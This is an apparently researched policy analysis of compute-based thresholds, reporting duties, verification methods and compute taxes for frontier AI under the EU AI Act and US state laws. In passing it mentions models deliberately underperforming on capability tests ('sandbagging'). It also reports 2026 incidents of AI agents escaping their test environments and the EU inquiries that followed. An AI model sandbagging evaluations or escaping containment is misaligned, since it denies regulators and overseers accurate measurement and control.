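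Inference creates a different problem, because a model can often solve harder tasks if it generates a longer chain of reasoning, or makes several attempts and picks the best one. This computation does not count towards a training threshold if it happens after release. Erben and colleagues consider it outside the scope of a rule for model developers, because the people using a model usually decide how much inference to pay for. That division of responsibility is sensible, but it means that two models with the same training compute may differ greatly in what they can do in practice.

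Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that these changes could undermine most existing frontier AI regulation. Pre-training needs huge amounts of text, and the supply is limited. He cites an estimate of about 300 trillion tokens worldwide, while leading models seemed to use about 15 trillion. If data or money limits pre-training, developers will look for other ways to improve their models, and more companies may be able to reach the frontier. Regulators could then no longer assume that the few companies with the largest training runs are the ones to watch.

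Caputo acknowledges that researchers disagreed about whether pre-training had reached such a limit, and outsiders still can't easily settle the question without compute figures for the closed frontier models of 2026. Heim and Koessler had expected post-training to bring steady gains, but not to let a model match one pre-trained with orders of magnitude more compute. The GPT-5 case is compatible with that, because it shows only that two models with similar training compute can switch places in capability. A filter with a wide margin can still work despite such reversals, but it would fail if developers could reach the frontier with a tenth or a hundredth of the usual training compute.

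For that situation, Caputo recommends more transparency from developers and closer monitoring of other inputs, including data, inference compute and new algorithms. These inputs are harder to measure than training compute. A regulator could learn from a cloud provider how many chips a company uses for inference, but an algorithm may be only an idea shared by a few employees.

### Should the line go up or down?

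If a threshold is supposed to catch every model with a certain level of capability, it has to fall as algorithms improve. After two years, a threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP would have to drop to $1.6 \times 10^{24}$ at the slowest rate in the table above, or $2.8 \times 10^{23}$ at the fastest. The lower figure is close to $10^{23}$ FLOP, and Epoch AI had already counted at least 201 models above $10^{23}$ by mid-2025.

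A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year as chips become cheaper and training runs grow, and a regulator may not have the staff to examine them all. In 2025, Erben and colleagues projected how many models would have passed $10^{25}$ FLOP by three dates up to August 2026. Their projections ranged from 25 to about 2,000. An office with enough staff to examine 25 models could do little with 2,000, and many of the additional models would be older or weaker ones that probably pose no systemic risk.

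If the threshold is instead meant to follow the frontier, it has to rise with the largest training runs. If those runs grow fourfold a year, a threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP would rise to $1.6 \times 10^{26}$ after two years, a hundred times the $1.6 \times 10^{24}$ that a constant level of capability would require. No figure in between can serve both purposes for long, so lawmakers have to choose one.

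The choice of threshold also depends on how well society adapts, which compute measurements don't capture. Heim and Koessler note that a capability may become less dangerous over time if, for instance, defenders use AI to find security flaws before attackers do. Regulators could then raise the threshold without increasing risk. But if attackers gain more from AI than defenders do, a capability that seems manageable today might later need closer oversight.

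The AI Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when developments such as "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" make this necessary. Heim and Koessler object that better algorithms make a model trained with a given amount of compute more capable, whereas cheaper hardware only lets more people afford that amount. Raising the threshold because chips are cheaper would reduce the regulator's work but leave equally risky models without oversight.

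### A threshold of $10^{26}$ with regular reviews

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to $10^{26}$ FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. The reviews would consider how many models are above the threshold, how much recent models have improved and how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient. The enforcement authority could also call an extra review after a breakthrough.

Reviewing the threshold every six months would fit the growth rate. At fourfold growth a year, training compute doubles in that time, so a regulator could double the threshold at each review. Starting from $10^{26}$ in August 2025, it would have reached $4 \times 10^{26}$ after two reviews. Training runs take two to six months, so developers would need warning of any change. The study suggests publishing a non-binding projected range for future thresholds.

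Raising the threshold to $10^{26}$ FLOP would make the borderline cases harder to measure. Llama 3.1 405B, at about $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, is clearly above the current EU threshold and would be clearly below the new one. Assuming a factor-of-two error, the doubtful cases would be models between $0.5 \times 10^{26}$ and $2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. Many of these would probably be closed models from large companies, about which outsiders know the least. The regulator would have fewer models to examine but would depend more on what their developers told it.

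A regulator could also set the threshold by formula, such as one-tenth of the compute of the largest known training run. This would save the regulator from choosing a new number, but someone would have to know how large that run was. A leading developer could change the threshold for everyone by revealing or withholding that figure. The formula would also not account for improvements in efficiency. Erben and colleagues tentatively prefer continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, which could combine several kinds of evidence. Developers would then be less certain about when the rules might change.

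Lawmakers have given regulators different amounts of freedom to make such changes. The Commission can amend the EU's figure through secondary legislation. California's Department of Technology can only send the state legislature annual recommendations. New York's new AI office can make rules to implement the RAISE Act, but the bill doesn't explicitly let it change the threshold. From 2028, the office must include any recommended changes to the law in an annual report.

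### Triggers other than training compute

A law could instead apply to models or companies on the basis of money, users or test results. Each would require a different measurement:

| Trigger | What someone has to measure | Known before training? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a training run | Chip-hours and their price | Approximately | Companies can calculate costs in different ways |
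| Company spending on AI development | Total spending, without linking it to one model | Approximately | Doesn't identify the risky model |
| Company revenue | Sales in the previous year | Yes | Unrelated to capability |
| Number of users | Active or registered users | No | Misses risks before release |
| Capability tests | Performance on chosen tasks | No | A poor result may be misleading |

Cost is closely related to compute. Erben and colleagues cite a conversion in which $10^{25}$ FLOP costs about $7 million. At that rate, the $100 million in New York's original law would buy about $1.4 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. But the computation a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.35 a year, so the same sum would buy about 4.5 times as much after five years. A law that sets a fixed sum therefore allows larger runs each year.

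Cost can also be hard to measure. A company that rents chips can use its bill, but one that owns them has to decide how much of their purchase price to assign to each training run. It is unclear whether to include salaries and failed experiments. Erben and colleagues conclude that cost thresholds are workable but have little advantage over compute thresholds.

According to JD Supra, New York's original law also had a test for companies, which defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute to train frontier models. This would have covered a company that trained several models, none of them exceptionally expensive, but a regulator would have had to separate spending on frontier models from everything else. A test based on all spending on AI research and development would avoid this and would include the experiments that most counts of training compute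 leave out.

To address small models that imitate larger ones, the same law covered some distilled models if their compute cost more than $5 million, or about $7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP at the rate above. To apply this rule, a regulator would have needed to know that a developer had trained on a frontier model's outputs, which is hard to establish from a finished model.

Revenue is the easiest of these to check, because companies already keep accounts. SB 53 and the RAISE Act use it to spare smaller companies the heavier duties, and it does this well. But it can also exempt a well-funded new company with few customers, even if its model is as capable as an established company's. Suppose a start-up raises $2 billion, trains a model with $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations and has sales of $50 million. Under SB 53 it is a frontier developer but not a large one, so it must publish basic information about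 its model but not a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

The number of users is a rough indicator of how much damage a faulty or misused model could do. The EU AI Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. However, nobody knows this number before release, and it doesn't indicate how dangerous a model would be if someone stole it from its developer's servers.

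Capability tests come closest to measuring what regulators want to know, but they need a trained model, skilled testers and considerable effort. Heim and Koessler explain that small changes in a question's wording can change the result, and that failing a task doesn't prove a model incapable of it. A developer could also choose favourable tests, or a model could deliberately underperform, which researchers call "sandbagging". Erben and colleagues suggest combining many benchmarks into one score. This would make the result depend less on any single test, but it would not remove the incentive to underperform.

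"Effective compute" is an attempt to combine compute with performance. If new algorithms let a developer get four times as much performance from each unit of compute as an older reference model did, a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP counts as $4 \times 10^{25}$. This would correct for algorithmic efficiency if everyone agreed on the reference model and the performance test, but they don't. Heim and Koessler advise against using it in regulation for now, although companies can use it internally to decide when to test a model.

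They would therefore keep compute as the first filter, then use capability tests to choose safeguards and correct the filter's errors. In the EU, for example, a provider could use its test results to rebut the presumption of systemic risk.

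## What can developers be required to report, and can the reports be checked?

A regulator can apply a compute threshold only if it knows which models exceed it. A reporting duty requires developers to supply the figures, which they already have because they planned the training run, paid for the chips and logged their use. It needs no new chips or meters, so it can start as soon as a law takes effect. Checking that the reported figures are correct, and that no developer has failed to report, is harder.

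### What the EU requires

The AI Act's *Article 52* (European Commission) requires a provider, the company that puts a model on the EU market, to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing $10^{25}$ FLOP, or of learning that it will. The notice must include the information needed to demonstrate this. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), that means a compute estimate and the method behind it, including any approximations.

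The provider can use the same notice to contest the presumption of systemic risk, but the extra duties apply while the Commission considers its argument. If the Commission discovers a model that nobody has reported, it can classify it as a systemic-risk model itself. It must also publish a list of systemic-risk models, without revealing trade secrets, so outsiders can see which models are missing.

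A second duty covers many more models. Under Article 53 and Annex XI of the Act, providers of general-purpose models must document the compute they used, the training time, the model's design and its known or estimated energy consumption. They only have to hand over this documentation when the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, requests it. A developer that estimates its model's training compute at $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP must therefore keep that figure on file, even though it doesn't have to send a notice.

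The European Commission says that providers of free and open-source models may be exempt from the documentation duty if they publish the model's parameters, they don't charge for it and it has no systemic risk. So an open model just below the threshold may come with neither a notice nor documentation, although outsiders can at least count its parameters.

### The US order and the state laws

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, covered clusters as well as training runs. Companies had to report runs above $10^{26}$ operations. They also had to report the existence and location of any cluster with a theoretical maximum speed above $10^{20}$ FLOP/s, as Erben and colleagues describe. At 40% utilisation, a cluster exactly at that line would need

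$$\frac{10^{26} \text{ FLOP}}{10^{20} \text{ FLOP/s} \times 0.4} = 2.5 \times 10^{6} \text{ s} \approx 29 \text{ days}$$

to complete a reportable run. The cluster line therefore picked out sites that could produce such a model in about a month. A company could not avoid the cluster duty by understating a run, because the duty applied whatever the chips were doing.

A cluster below the speed threshold could still produce a reportable model. At a sixth of the threshold speed, training would take about six months, which is long for a training run, and only the duty to report the run would apply. Whether a cluster exceeds the threshold can also depend on the number format. xAI's 100,000 H100s in Memphis had a peak speed of about $9.9 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, just under the threshold, and about twice that with 8-bit numbers. A cluster rule has to specify the format, or companies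 near the threshold can choose one that keeps them below it.

The order also required cloud companies to identify foreign customers who were training highly capable models and to report the training to the government. Heim and colleagues proposed extending the requirement to domestic customers, so that the government would also learn about risks arising at home.

Since the revocation, new reporting duties in the US have come from the states. New York requires large frontier developers to register, and Illinois's frontier AI law provides for audits. Officials can use a register to see which companies to expect reports from, but not how many runs they have carried out. An outside auditor can check a developer's compute records if the audit covers them, but an audit of safety procedures need not include a recount of a model's FLOP.

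### When does a developer know?

The EU's two-week period can start when it "becomes known" that a model will pass the threshold, but the Act doesn't say when that is. Erben and colleagues divide the development of a model into six points at which the developer knows progressively more about the run's final size:

| Point | Typical timing | What the developer knows | Drawback of notifying then |
|---|---|---|---|
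| Infrastructure planning | 3 to 12 months before training | Design ideas, approximate model size, the most compute available | Very high uncertainty |
| Architectural design | 1 to 3 months before | Design, rough number of parameters, amount of data | Estimate still quite uncertain |
| Scaling experiments | 2 to 6 weeks before | Results of small trial runs | Method may still change |
| Resource commitment | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration, chips set aside for the run | Regulator has little time to prepare |
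| Start of training | Day 0 | Actual speed and utilisation | Developer has already committed the money |
| End of training | Usually 2 to 6 months later | Final total | Too late to prevent anything |

Suppose a developer plans to use 6,000 H100s for 60 days. During infrastructure planning, it may know only that utilisation will probably be between 20% and 60%. That gives $0.6 \times 10^{25}$ to $1.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, so it can't tell whether the model will pass the EU threshold. If its scaling experiments then show a utilisation of 38% to 42%, the range narrows to between $1.17 \times 10^{25}$ and $1.29 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, all of it above the threshold. The developer could still change the plan, for example by shortening the run, but this becomes much less likely once it has set aside the chips and fixed the configuration.

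Erben and colleagues propose that developers notify the regulator when they commit resources to a training run, because by then they can estimate its compute confidently but haven't yet used most of it. Notice during infrastructure planning would give the regulator up to a year to prepare, but many of the planned runs would change or never happen. Notice after training would give an exact figure, but too late to decide whether the developer needed to take precautions before training.

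The study gives inconsistent figures for how long before training developers commit resources. Its table gives a few days to two weeks, while its summary gives one to three weeks in one place and three to four in another. If developers have two weeks from commitment to notify, the notice could come before or after training starts, depending on which figure is right. A developer that commits its chips four weeks ahead must notify at least two weeks before training starts, but one that commits them three days ahead could wait until day 11 of the run. On a cluster at the old US threshold, the model would by then have been trained with almost $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, nearly four times the EU threshold.

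The Commission's guidance leaves less room for such delays. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models Becoming Applicable* reports that the Commission tells providers to estimate their compute before pre-training starts. A company that follows this advice can hardly claim mid-run that it has only just learned how large the run will be.

At resource commitment, there is no trained model to test, so Erben and colleagues recommend a short notice at that point, a more detailed one after training, and another when the model is final. The first notice would describe the cluster, the expected utilisation and number format, the shortest and longest planned duration, and the assumptions behind the estimate. They also mention that the regulator could learn something about risk at this stage by asking the developer to predict the model's test results. If the predictions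 turn out badly wrong, the regulator knows that the developer doesn't understand its own model well, and could impose further requirements.

This scheme assumes a training run has a beginning. Some developers may move towards updating their models continuously, so that compute builds up with no single moment of commitment. The study suggests that the duty could then start when a developer commits to a training programme it expects to pass the threshold within a set period. If one company continues training another's model, the duty would start once it is reasonably certain that the combined total will pass the threshold. The study recommends that regulators define "reasonable certainty", since both rules depend on it.

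### Checking a declared figure

Heim and colleagues warned in 2024 that reports by AI companies may be unreliable, because companies have growing incentives to obscure the results. They also noted that practical ways to check reports, such as random spot checks, had not been developed under either the US order or the EU's then-proposed Act. A regulator can more easily compare a declared figure with other figures that should match it.

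The easiest check is to compare the results of the hardware and parameter methods, which is why Erben and colleagues want developers to report both. They suggest treating a more than tenfold gap as implausible and therefore as evidence of non-compliance. This margin is very generous, because honest estimates usually agree to within a factor of two.

Suppose a run took $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and the developer wants to declare $0.9 \times 10^{25}$, just below the EU threshold. If it understates only the number of tokens, the parameter estimate falls to $0.9 \times 10^{25}$ while the hardware estimate stays at $5 \times 10^{25}$. The estimates then differ by a factor of about 5.6, so the developer would pass a test that allows a gap of up to tenfold. A regulator would do better to presume a violation at a tenfold gap and ask for an explanation of any gap much above twofold. The study allows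 for this, since the regulator can request a detailed justification and the inputs to both formulas.

A more careful developer would understate its chip-hours by the same factor, and the two estimates would then agree. Comparing a developer's own figures can't detect this kind of fraud, as Erben and colleagues acknowledge, so detecting it requires a figure that someone else recorded.

Energy use could provide a check on reported compute. If a developer reports 20 gigawatt-hours for a run on H100s, at about 1.45 kilowatts per chip, the run used about 14 million chip-hours and performed at most $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, the total at full speed. A declared total of $0.8 \times 10^{25}$ would imply 16% utilisation, which is below the typical range and would give the regulator a reason to ask why. But a declared total anywhere from about $1 \times 10^{25}$ to $3 \times 10^{25}$ would look normal,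 so this check catches only large discrepancies.

The energy figure may not be independent evidence, because Annex XI accepts an estimate, which a developer may have calculated from its chip-hours. An electricity bill would be better, provided the regulator could separate the training run's energy use from everything else at the site. Erben and colleagues say the energy data would need to be detailed enough for this, and suggest companies' environmental reports as another possible source.

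Cloud providers' records of a developer's jobs are a more direct check on its reports, unless the provider and the developer are close partners or parts of the same company.

### Looking for undeclared runs

When a company hasn't declared a training run, the regulator has no reported figure to check and must first work out who could have carried out the run. The EU can narrow this search because its duties fall on companies that place models on the EU market. The Commission can therefore begin with the models available there and ask how each was trained. A model that a company uses only internally can also count as placed on the market if it is essential to a product or service that the company provides to others.

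In 2026, AI agents from several companies escaped their test environments, which raised questions about the limits of this approach. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official says that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Some legal experts think the Act covers only models already on the market. A regulator that wanted to know about every large run, whether or not the model was released, would have to look for the runs directly.

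A regulator could ask cloud providers who their largest customers are. Under the know-your-customer scheme that Erben and colleagues describe, the regulator could consult providers' identity records when it suspected a particular company, or require providers to report customers who met certain risk criteria.

A register of clusters would also cover companies that own their chips. Officials could start with public statements, such as Meta's announcement that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s. They could add reports from cluster owners, as under the US order, and records of large sales from chip vendors. Satellite images and energy data could help them find what the owners leave out.

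In the EU, the register would need a much lower cluster threshold than the one in the US order. A cluster of $10^{19}$ FLOP/s, or about 10,000 H100s, reaches the EU training threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP in 29 days, and about 1,600 H100s could reach it in six months. Clusters of a given speed also become harder to detect as chips improve. Based on the 8-bit speed and power figures for the Blackwell chips at Colossus 2, a site at the old US threshold would need about 20,000 chips and 43 megawatts. That is less than half the size below which Epoch AI finds data centres difficult to track.

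Even a complete register would only identify companies to question. Meta's 350,000 H100s could perform $10^{25}$ FLOP in about 20 hours at 40% utilisation, so knowing that they exist tells us almost nothing about any particular run.

Benchmark scores can be used to check reported compute without access to the hardware. Erben and colleagues propose investigating models that score unusually well for their declared compute. But better training methods can also raise scores. If efficiency has tripled since someone last calibrated the relationship between compute and scores, a developer that truthfully reports $0.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP will appear to have used $1.5 \times 10^{25}$. A distilled model could look suspicious for the same reason. Benchmark scores can help decide whom to question, but penalising a company on a score alone would be unfair.

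Employees may know both the true figure and the one their company declared, as well as any runs it didn't declare. Whistleblowing is therefore one of the few checks that could expose false records that are consistent with one another. But it depends on someone taking a personal risk, so a regulator can't order it when needed.

### What the EU can use already

The Commission's strongest legal powers concern documents held by the developer. Its position on the other checks is mixed:

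| Check | Useful for | Available under existing EU law? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the two counting methods | Declared figures | Yes, the Commission can request the documents and inputs |
| Energy data | Declared figures | Yes, but the required data may not be detailed enough |
| Cloud providers' records | Declared figures | Unclear, though developers can volunteer them |
| Customer checks | Undeclared runs | Unclear |
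| Register of clusters | Undeclared runs | Yes from public information, but a reporting duty would probably need a new law |
| Benchmark performance | Both | Yes, where the Commission can test the model |
| Whistleblowers | Both | Yes, EU whistleblower protection applies |

The checks marked unclear are also harder because about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, according to figures cited by Erben and colleagues. The EU would need other governments' help or have to enforce its law abroad. In the meantime, they suggest that developers voluntarily ask their cloud providers for usage records and submit them as proof. Honest developers near the threshold might welcome this. The regulator could also note any refusals, since developers with something to hide would decline.

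The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can request documentation, evaluate models, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August.

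Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One covered model security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Each request must include a warning about possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation of the model.

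The Commission has since concentrated on the escaped agents. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December 2026 or January 2027, though a spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

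None of these accounts mentions a check on a declared compute figure. Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure environments to test models, so that it won't depend only on what providers tell it. Those tests could reveal what a model can do and supply scores for the benchmark method, but they wouldn't directly show how much compute went into the model.

In an open letter, a group of civil society organisations, researchers and members of the European Parliament has asked EU leaders to develop the capacity to verify claims about compute use and evaluation results. The signatories object that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

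The Commission has made more progress on whistleblowers. It has introduced a tool for reporting suspected breaches, and Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* says submissions are confidential. The AI Act also applies the EU's whistleblower directive, which requires protection for people who report breaches. Erben and colleagues leave open whether employees of AI companies need further safeguards.

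### Confidentiality and burden

A notice sent before training describes a product that competitors don't yet know about, and it may reveal the size of the cluster, the planned finishing date and something about the model's design. The EU tries to protect this information partly by having providers submit their documents through a dedicated platform called EU SEND. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the platform ensures that the information remains confidential and authentic.

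Regulators can also reduce the damage from a leak by asking for less information. The hardware figures are enough for a first estimate, so the developer could withhold its parameter and token counts until after training, when the regulator has more reason to compare the two methods. This would weaken the early notice a little, because nobody could cross-check it right away. Erben and colleagues want basic architectural details from the start, but they also say that documentation should be proportionate to what the regulator needs to verify.

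Cloud companies object that customers trust them with confidential work. Heim and colleagues point out that governments already give private companies similar tasks, such as requiring cloud companies to detect and report child sexual abuse material and airlines to check passengers' identities. These comparisons don't settle how much a cloud company should disclose about a customer whom nobody suspects. Erben and colleagues would reserve more intrusive monitoring for high-risk companies suspected of persistent fraud.

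How much work reporting takes depends mainly on what the law makes developers count. A company about to spend millions of dollars on chips will have planned the training run in detail, so reporting the main compute figure takes little extra work. Tracking every smaller contribution takes more. A lobbying submission on the EU's rules, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, asks the Commission to drop the duty to track compute used for synthetic data, arguing that a developer is unlikely to use all of a generated dataset in its final training run.

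That is a fair description of how developers work, but the Commission's rules explicitly include discarded data. The extra work is unnecessary for many developers. If pre-training alone took $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, the model is above the EU threshold however much the synthetic data adds, and a rough figure for the rest would be enough. Detailed records matter for a developer whose total without synthetic data is a little below $10^{25}$ FLOP. Regulators could limit the burden by requiring detailed records only in such cases, as long as the developer can show that its estimate for everything else is sound.

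## Could a levy be charged on training runs?

A levy would turn an estimate of compute into a bill, so every error in the count would change what the developer owes.

### What an error costs

Take an invented rate of $0.10 per $10^{18}$ FLOP. A run of $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, about the size of the one behind Llama 3.1 405B, would owe

$$\frac{4 \times 10^{25}}{10^{18}} \times \$0.10 = \$4 \text{ million}.$$

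At about $7 million per $10^{25}$ FLOP, the conversion that Erben and colleagues cite, the computation itself would cost $28 million, so the levy would add about 14%. If the auditor's count were twice the true figure, the developer would owe $8 million. The same errors make no difference to whether this model is above the EU threshold:

| Possible error in the count | FLOP counted | Above $10^{25}$? | Levy owed |
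|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4 \times 10^{25}$ | Yes | $4 million |
| 30%, the European Commission's tolerance | $2.8$ to $5.2 \times 10^{25}$ | Yes | $2.8 to $5.2 million |
| Factor of 2, a large gap between the counting methods | $2$ to $8 \times 10^{25}$ | Yes | $2 to $8 million |
| Factor of 2.4, an outsider who knows only the chips | $1.7$ to $9.6 \times 10^{25}$ | Yes | $1.7 to $9.6 million |

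If the law let them, developers would also choose whichever of the two counting methods gave the lower figure. If the methods gave $4 \times 10^{25}$ and $2.9 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, a typical gap, choosing the lower figure would save a developer $1.1 million. A tax law would therefore have to prescribe a single method and specify what counts, for example whether to include the compute used to generate synthetic data that is later discarded.

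Some counting rules that make sense for a threshold would be unfair in a tax. For example, the Commission's wording suggests adding up the compute of all the models that go into a merged model. If a developer merged ten models on which it had already paid the levy, it would be charged twice for the same work.

Lawmakers would probably want to exempt small runs. If they exempted runs below $10^{25}$ FLOP but charged larger runs for all their computation, a run just above the threshold would owe $1 million, and developers would stop just short of it. Charging only for the computation above the threshold would avoid this jump.

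### What was the computation for?

Under a flat rate, the amount owed doesn't depend on which model a training job served, but it does under the blogger thezvi's proposal for a rate that rises with the size of the run. Suppose the rate is $0.10 per $10^{18}$ FLOP for the first $10^{25}$ FLOP and $0.30 after that. A developer would owe $10 million for one run of $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, but only $4 million for four runs of $10^{25}$ FLOP each. It could therefore save $6 million by presenting one run as four, perhaps by training parts of a model separately and declaring each part as a separate model.

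Even a flat levy requires separating training from inference, which is hard because much of reinforcement learning consists of inference and a chatbot's conversations can later become training data. Faivre and Cen raise a similar problem with search engines. Search results can indirectly supply training data, so it is unclear whether the electricity search engines use is AI-related. If a company's chips perform $10^{26}$ FLOP in a year and 60% of that is training, it owes $6 million, but only $3 million if it can pass off half of the training as inference. Albrecht expects any compute tax to have this problem, because companies will relabel their work to escape a narrow definition, while a broad one "taxes everything with a processor".

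Charging the same rate for all AI compute would remove the need to separate training from inference, but most of the money would then come from inference. *AI Cap-and-Trade* estimates that an average query to a model with half a trillion parameters takes about $8 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP, and cites a figure of 2.5 billion prompts a day for OpenAI. At those rates, the company would use about $7.3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP a year and owe $73 million, 18 times the levy on the example run.

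Faivre and Cen also warn that a tax on any form of training could discourage smaller companies from adapting existing models to their own needs. At the invented rate, the tax would be small. Fine-tuning Llama on example answers took roughly $3.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, so the tax on it would be $35,000.

### Developers with their own data centres, and runs abroad

If a developer is its own compute provider, a tax authority has no cloud invoice to check the developer's tax bill against. Irwin and colleagues, who want compute providers to audit a token tax, say the same requirements would apply to a company that is both developer and provider, which would leave that company auditing itself.

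Faivre and Cen point out that a tax on purchases of compute could encourage large developers to build their own data centres. A government could prevent this by taxing internal use as well. That tax would have to be an amount per unit, such as a chip-hour, because internal use has no sale price on which to charge a percentage.

Developers could also move training abroad. A trained model is a file, so a developer can train it in one country and sell access to it in another. Squire Patton Boggs' *Will businesses be taxed for using AI?* notes that chips, data centres, cloud networks and developers are spread across many countries, which makes it unclear where a FLOP tax should apply. It warns that without international coordination, developers may move compute-heavy work to places with lower taxes.

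A government could instead charge the levy when a developer puts a model on the domestic market, wherever it was trained. For models trained abroad, the tax authority would then depend on foreign records to count the training compute. A developer selling a model in 20 countries might also owe the levy 20 times, unless those countries agreed to credit one another's charges.

The US might penalise its companies for building AI data centres abroad. In November 2026 President Trump said that companies that did so would face "a tremendous tax", according to AP's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*. He gave no details and said he hadn't yet told his officials about the plan.

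### What does someone already meter?

A government that can't count FLOP reliably could tax something related to it. Most of the alternatives already have a meter or an invoice, though often not one that shows what the chips were doing:

| Tax base | Who measures it now | Does it reach training? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP | Developers, by estimate | Yes | No independent meter |
| Chip-hours | Compute providers, for billing; owners, in their own logs | Yes, along with other work | Nobody outside the company checks an owner's logs |
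| Chips owned | Sellers, and owners in their accounts | Only indirectly | Idle chips owe as much as busy ones |
| Electricity | Utilities | Yes, along with everything else on the site | Doesn't separate AI from other computing |
| Tokens sold | AI companies, for billing | No | Also misses models that companies run for themselves |
| Cloud spending | Cloud companies, through invoices | Only on rented chips | Misses developers' own data centres |

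Suppose a developer trains the example model on 16,384 H100s, the size of Meta's cluster for Llama 3.1, at 40% utilisation. The run takes about 71 days, or 28 million chip-hours. A charge of 14 cents per chip-hour would raise about $4 million, the same as the FLOP levy, without requiring an estimate of utilisation. At 20% utilisation, the same computation would take twice as many chip-hours, and the developer would owe about $8 million. The charge would therefore reward developers for keeping their chips busy, but two developers who did the same amount of training could pay very different amounts. The rate would also have to vary by type of chip, since a Blackwell chip can do about 2.5 times as much work per hour as an H100.

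A tax on chips would instead depend on their value. At $30,000 per H100, the figure given in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, the cluster's chips are worth about $490 million. An annual tax of 1% would raise about $4.9 million, regardless of how many models the developer trained that year.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026) treat this difference between the stock of hardware and the flow of use as central. A tax on hardware is a tax on capital, so it discourages companies from investing in hardware. A tax on tokens or other uses of compute can work like a sales tax if it falls on final consumption, such as a person's chatbot subscription. They would exempt businesses that use AI to produce something else.

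A training-run levy is a tax on the flow, but it doesn't fall on final consumption, because developers train models to sell services later. Korinek and Lockwood's argument for taxing the flow therefore doesn't extend to training, and they advise exempting AI development from compute taxes. They make an exception for a distant future in which AI systems own most capital and reinvest what they produce instead of selling it to people. Governments would then have to tax capital directly, because little else would be left to tax. In their simplest model, the best tax rate depends only on how much more people value consumption now than later. If people discount the future by 4% a year, the rate is 4%.

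### What governments tax now

No jurisdiction appears to tax training runs as such. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on data centres, chips, data and AI companies, including taxes on electricity, cloud computing, computer equipment and tokens. It lists no tax on the FLOP used in a training run.

The closest existing tax to a levy on training runs is Virginia's tax on data-centre electricity. Governor Abigail Spanberger signed it on 30 June 2026 as part of the state budget, bill HB 30, according to BDO's *Virginia Enacts Unprecedented Electricity Consumption Tax on Data Centers*. The law, Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026), charges operators $0.011 per kilowatt-hour from 1 July 2026 until the end of June 2028. The state planned the first collection for September 2026.

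The law avoids most of the measurement problems of a FLOP levy because it taxes all electricity used at a data centre, whatever the computers are doing. A bank's data centre therefore pays the same rate as an AI cluster. The tax applies only to sites with equipment for at least one megawatt of power and cooling, and facilities that mainly provide internet access or communications are exempt. If several companies share a site, whoever is responsible for the electricity account owes the tax. Utilities add it to their invoices as a separate line.

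Virginia also has rules for data centres that generate their own power, a situation similar to that of developers that own their chips. The operator reports its consumption every quarter to the state's environmental agency, which verifies the figures with the utilities regulator. Electricity consumption is easier to check than FLOP because standard meters measure it.

Virginia keeps at most $600 million a year and refunds the rest to operators in proportion to what they paid. Operators would reach that limit at about 55 billion kilowatt-hours a year, an average draw of 6.2 gigawatts. If they used 80 billion, the refunds would cut the average rate to about 0.75 cents per kilowatt-hour, so the tax would do less to discourage electricity use as use grew. Wingfield (2026), in *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax*, reports that the state also kept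 its sales-tax exemption for data-centre equipment. Virginia therefore still favours investment in data centres while taxing their electricity use.

For the example run, Virginia's tax would be much less than the invented levy. At 1.45 kilowatts per chip, the H100s would use about 41 million kilowatt-hours, not counting cooling, and the developer would owe about $450,000. Blackwell chips at the same utilisation and number format would use about 24 million kilowatt-hours, and the developer would owe about $260,000. An electricity tax therefore gives developers an incentive to use efficient chips, while a FLOP levy would be the same with either chip.

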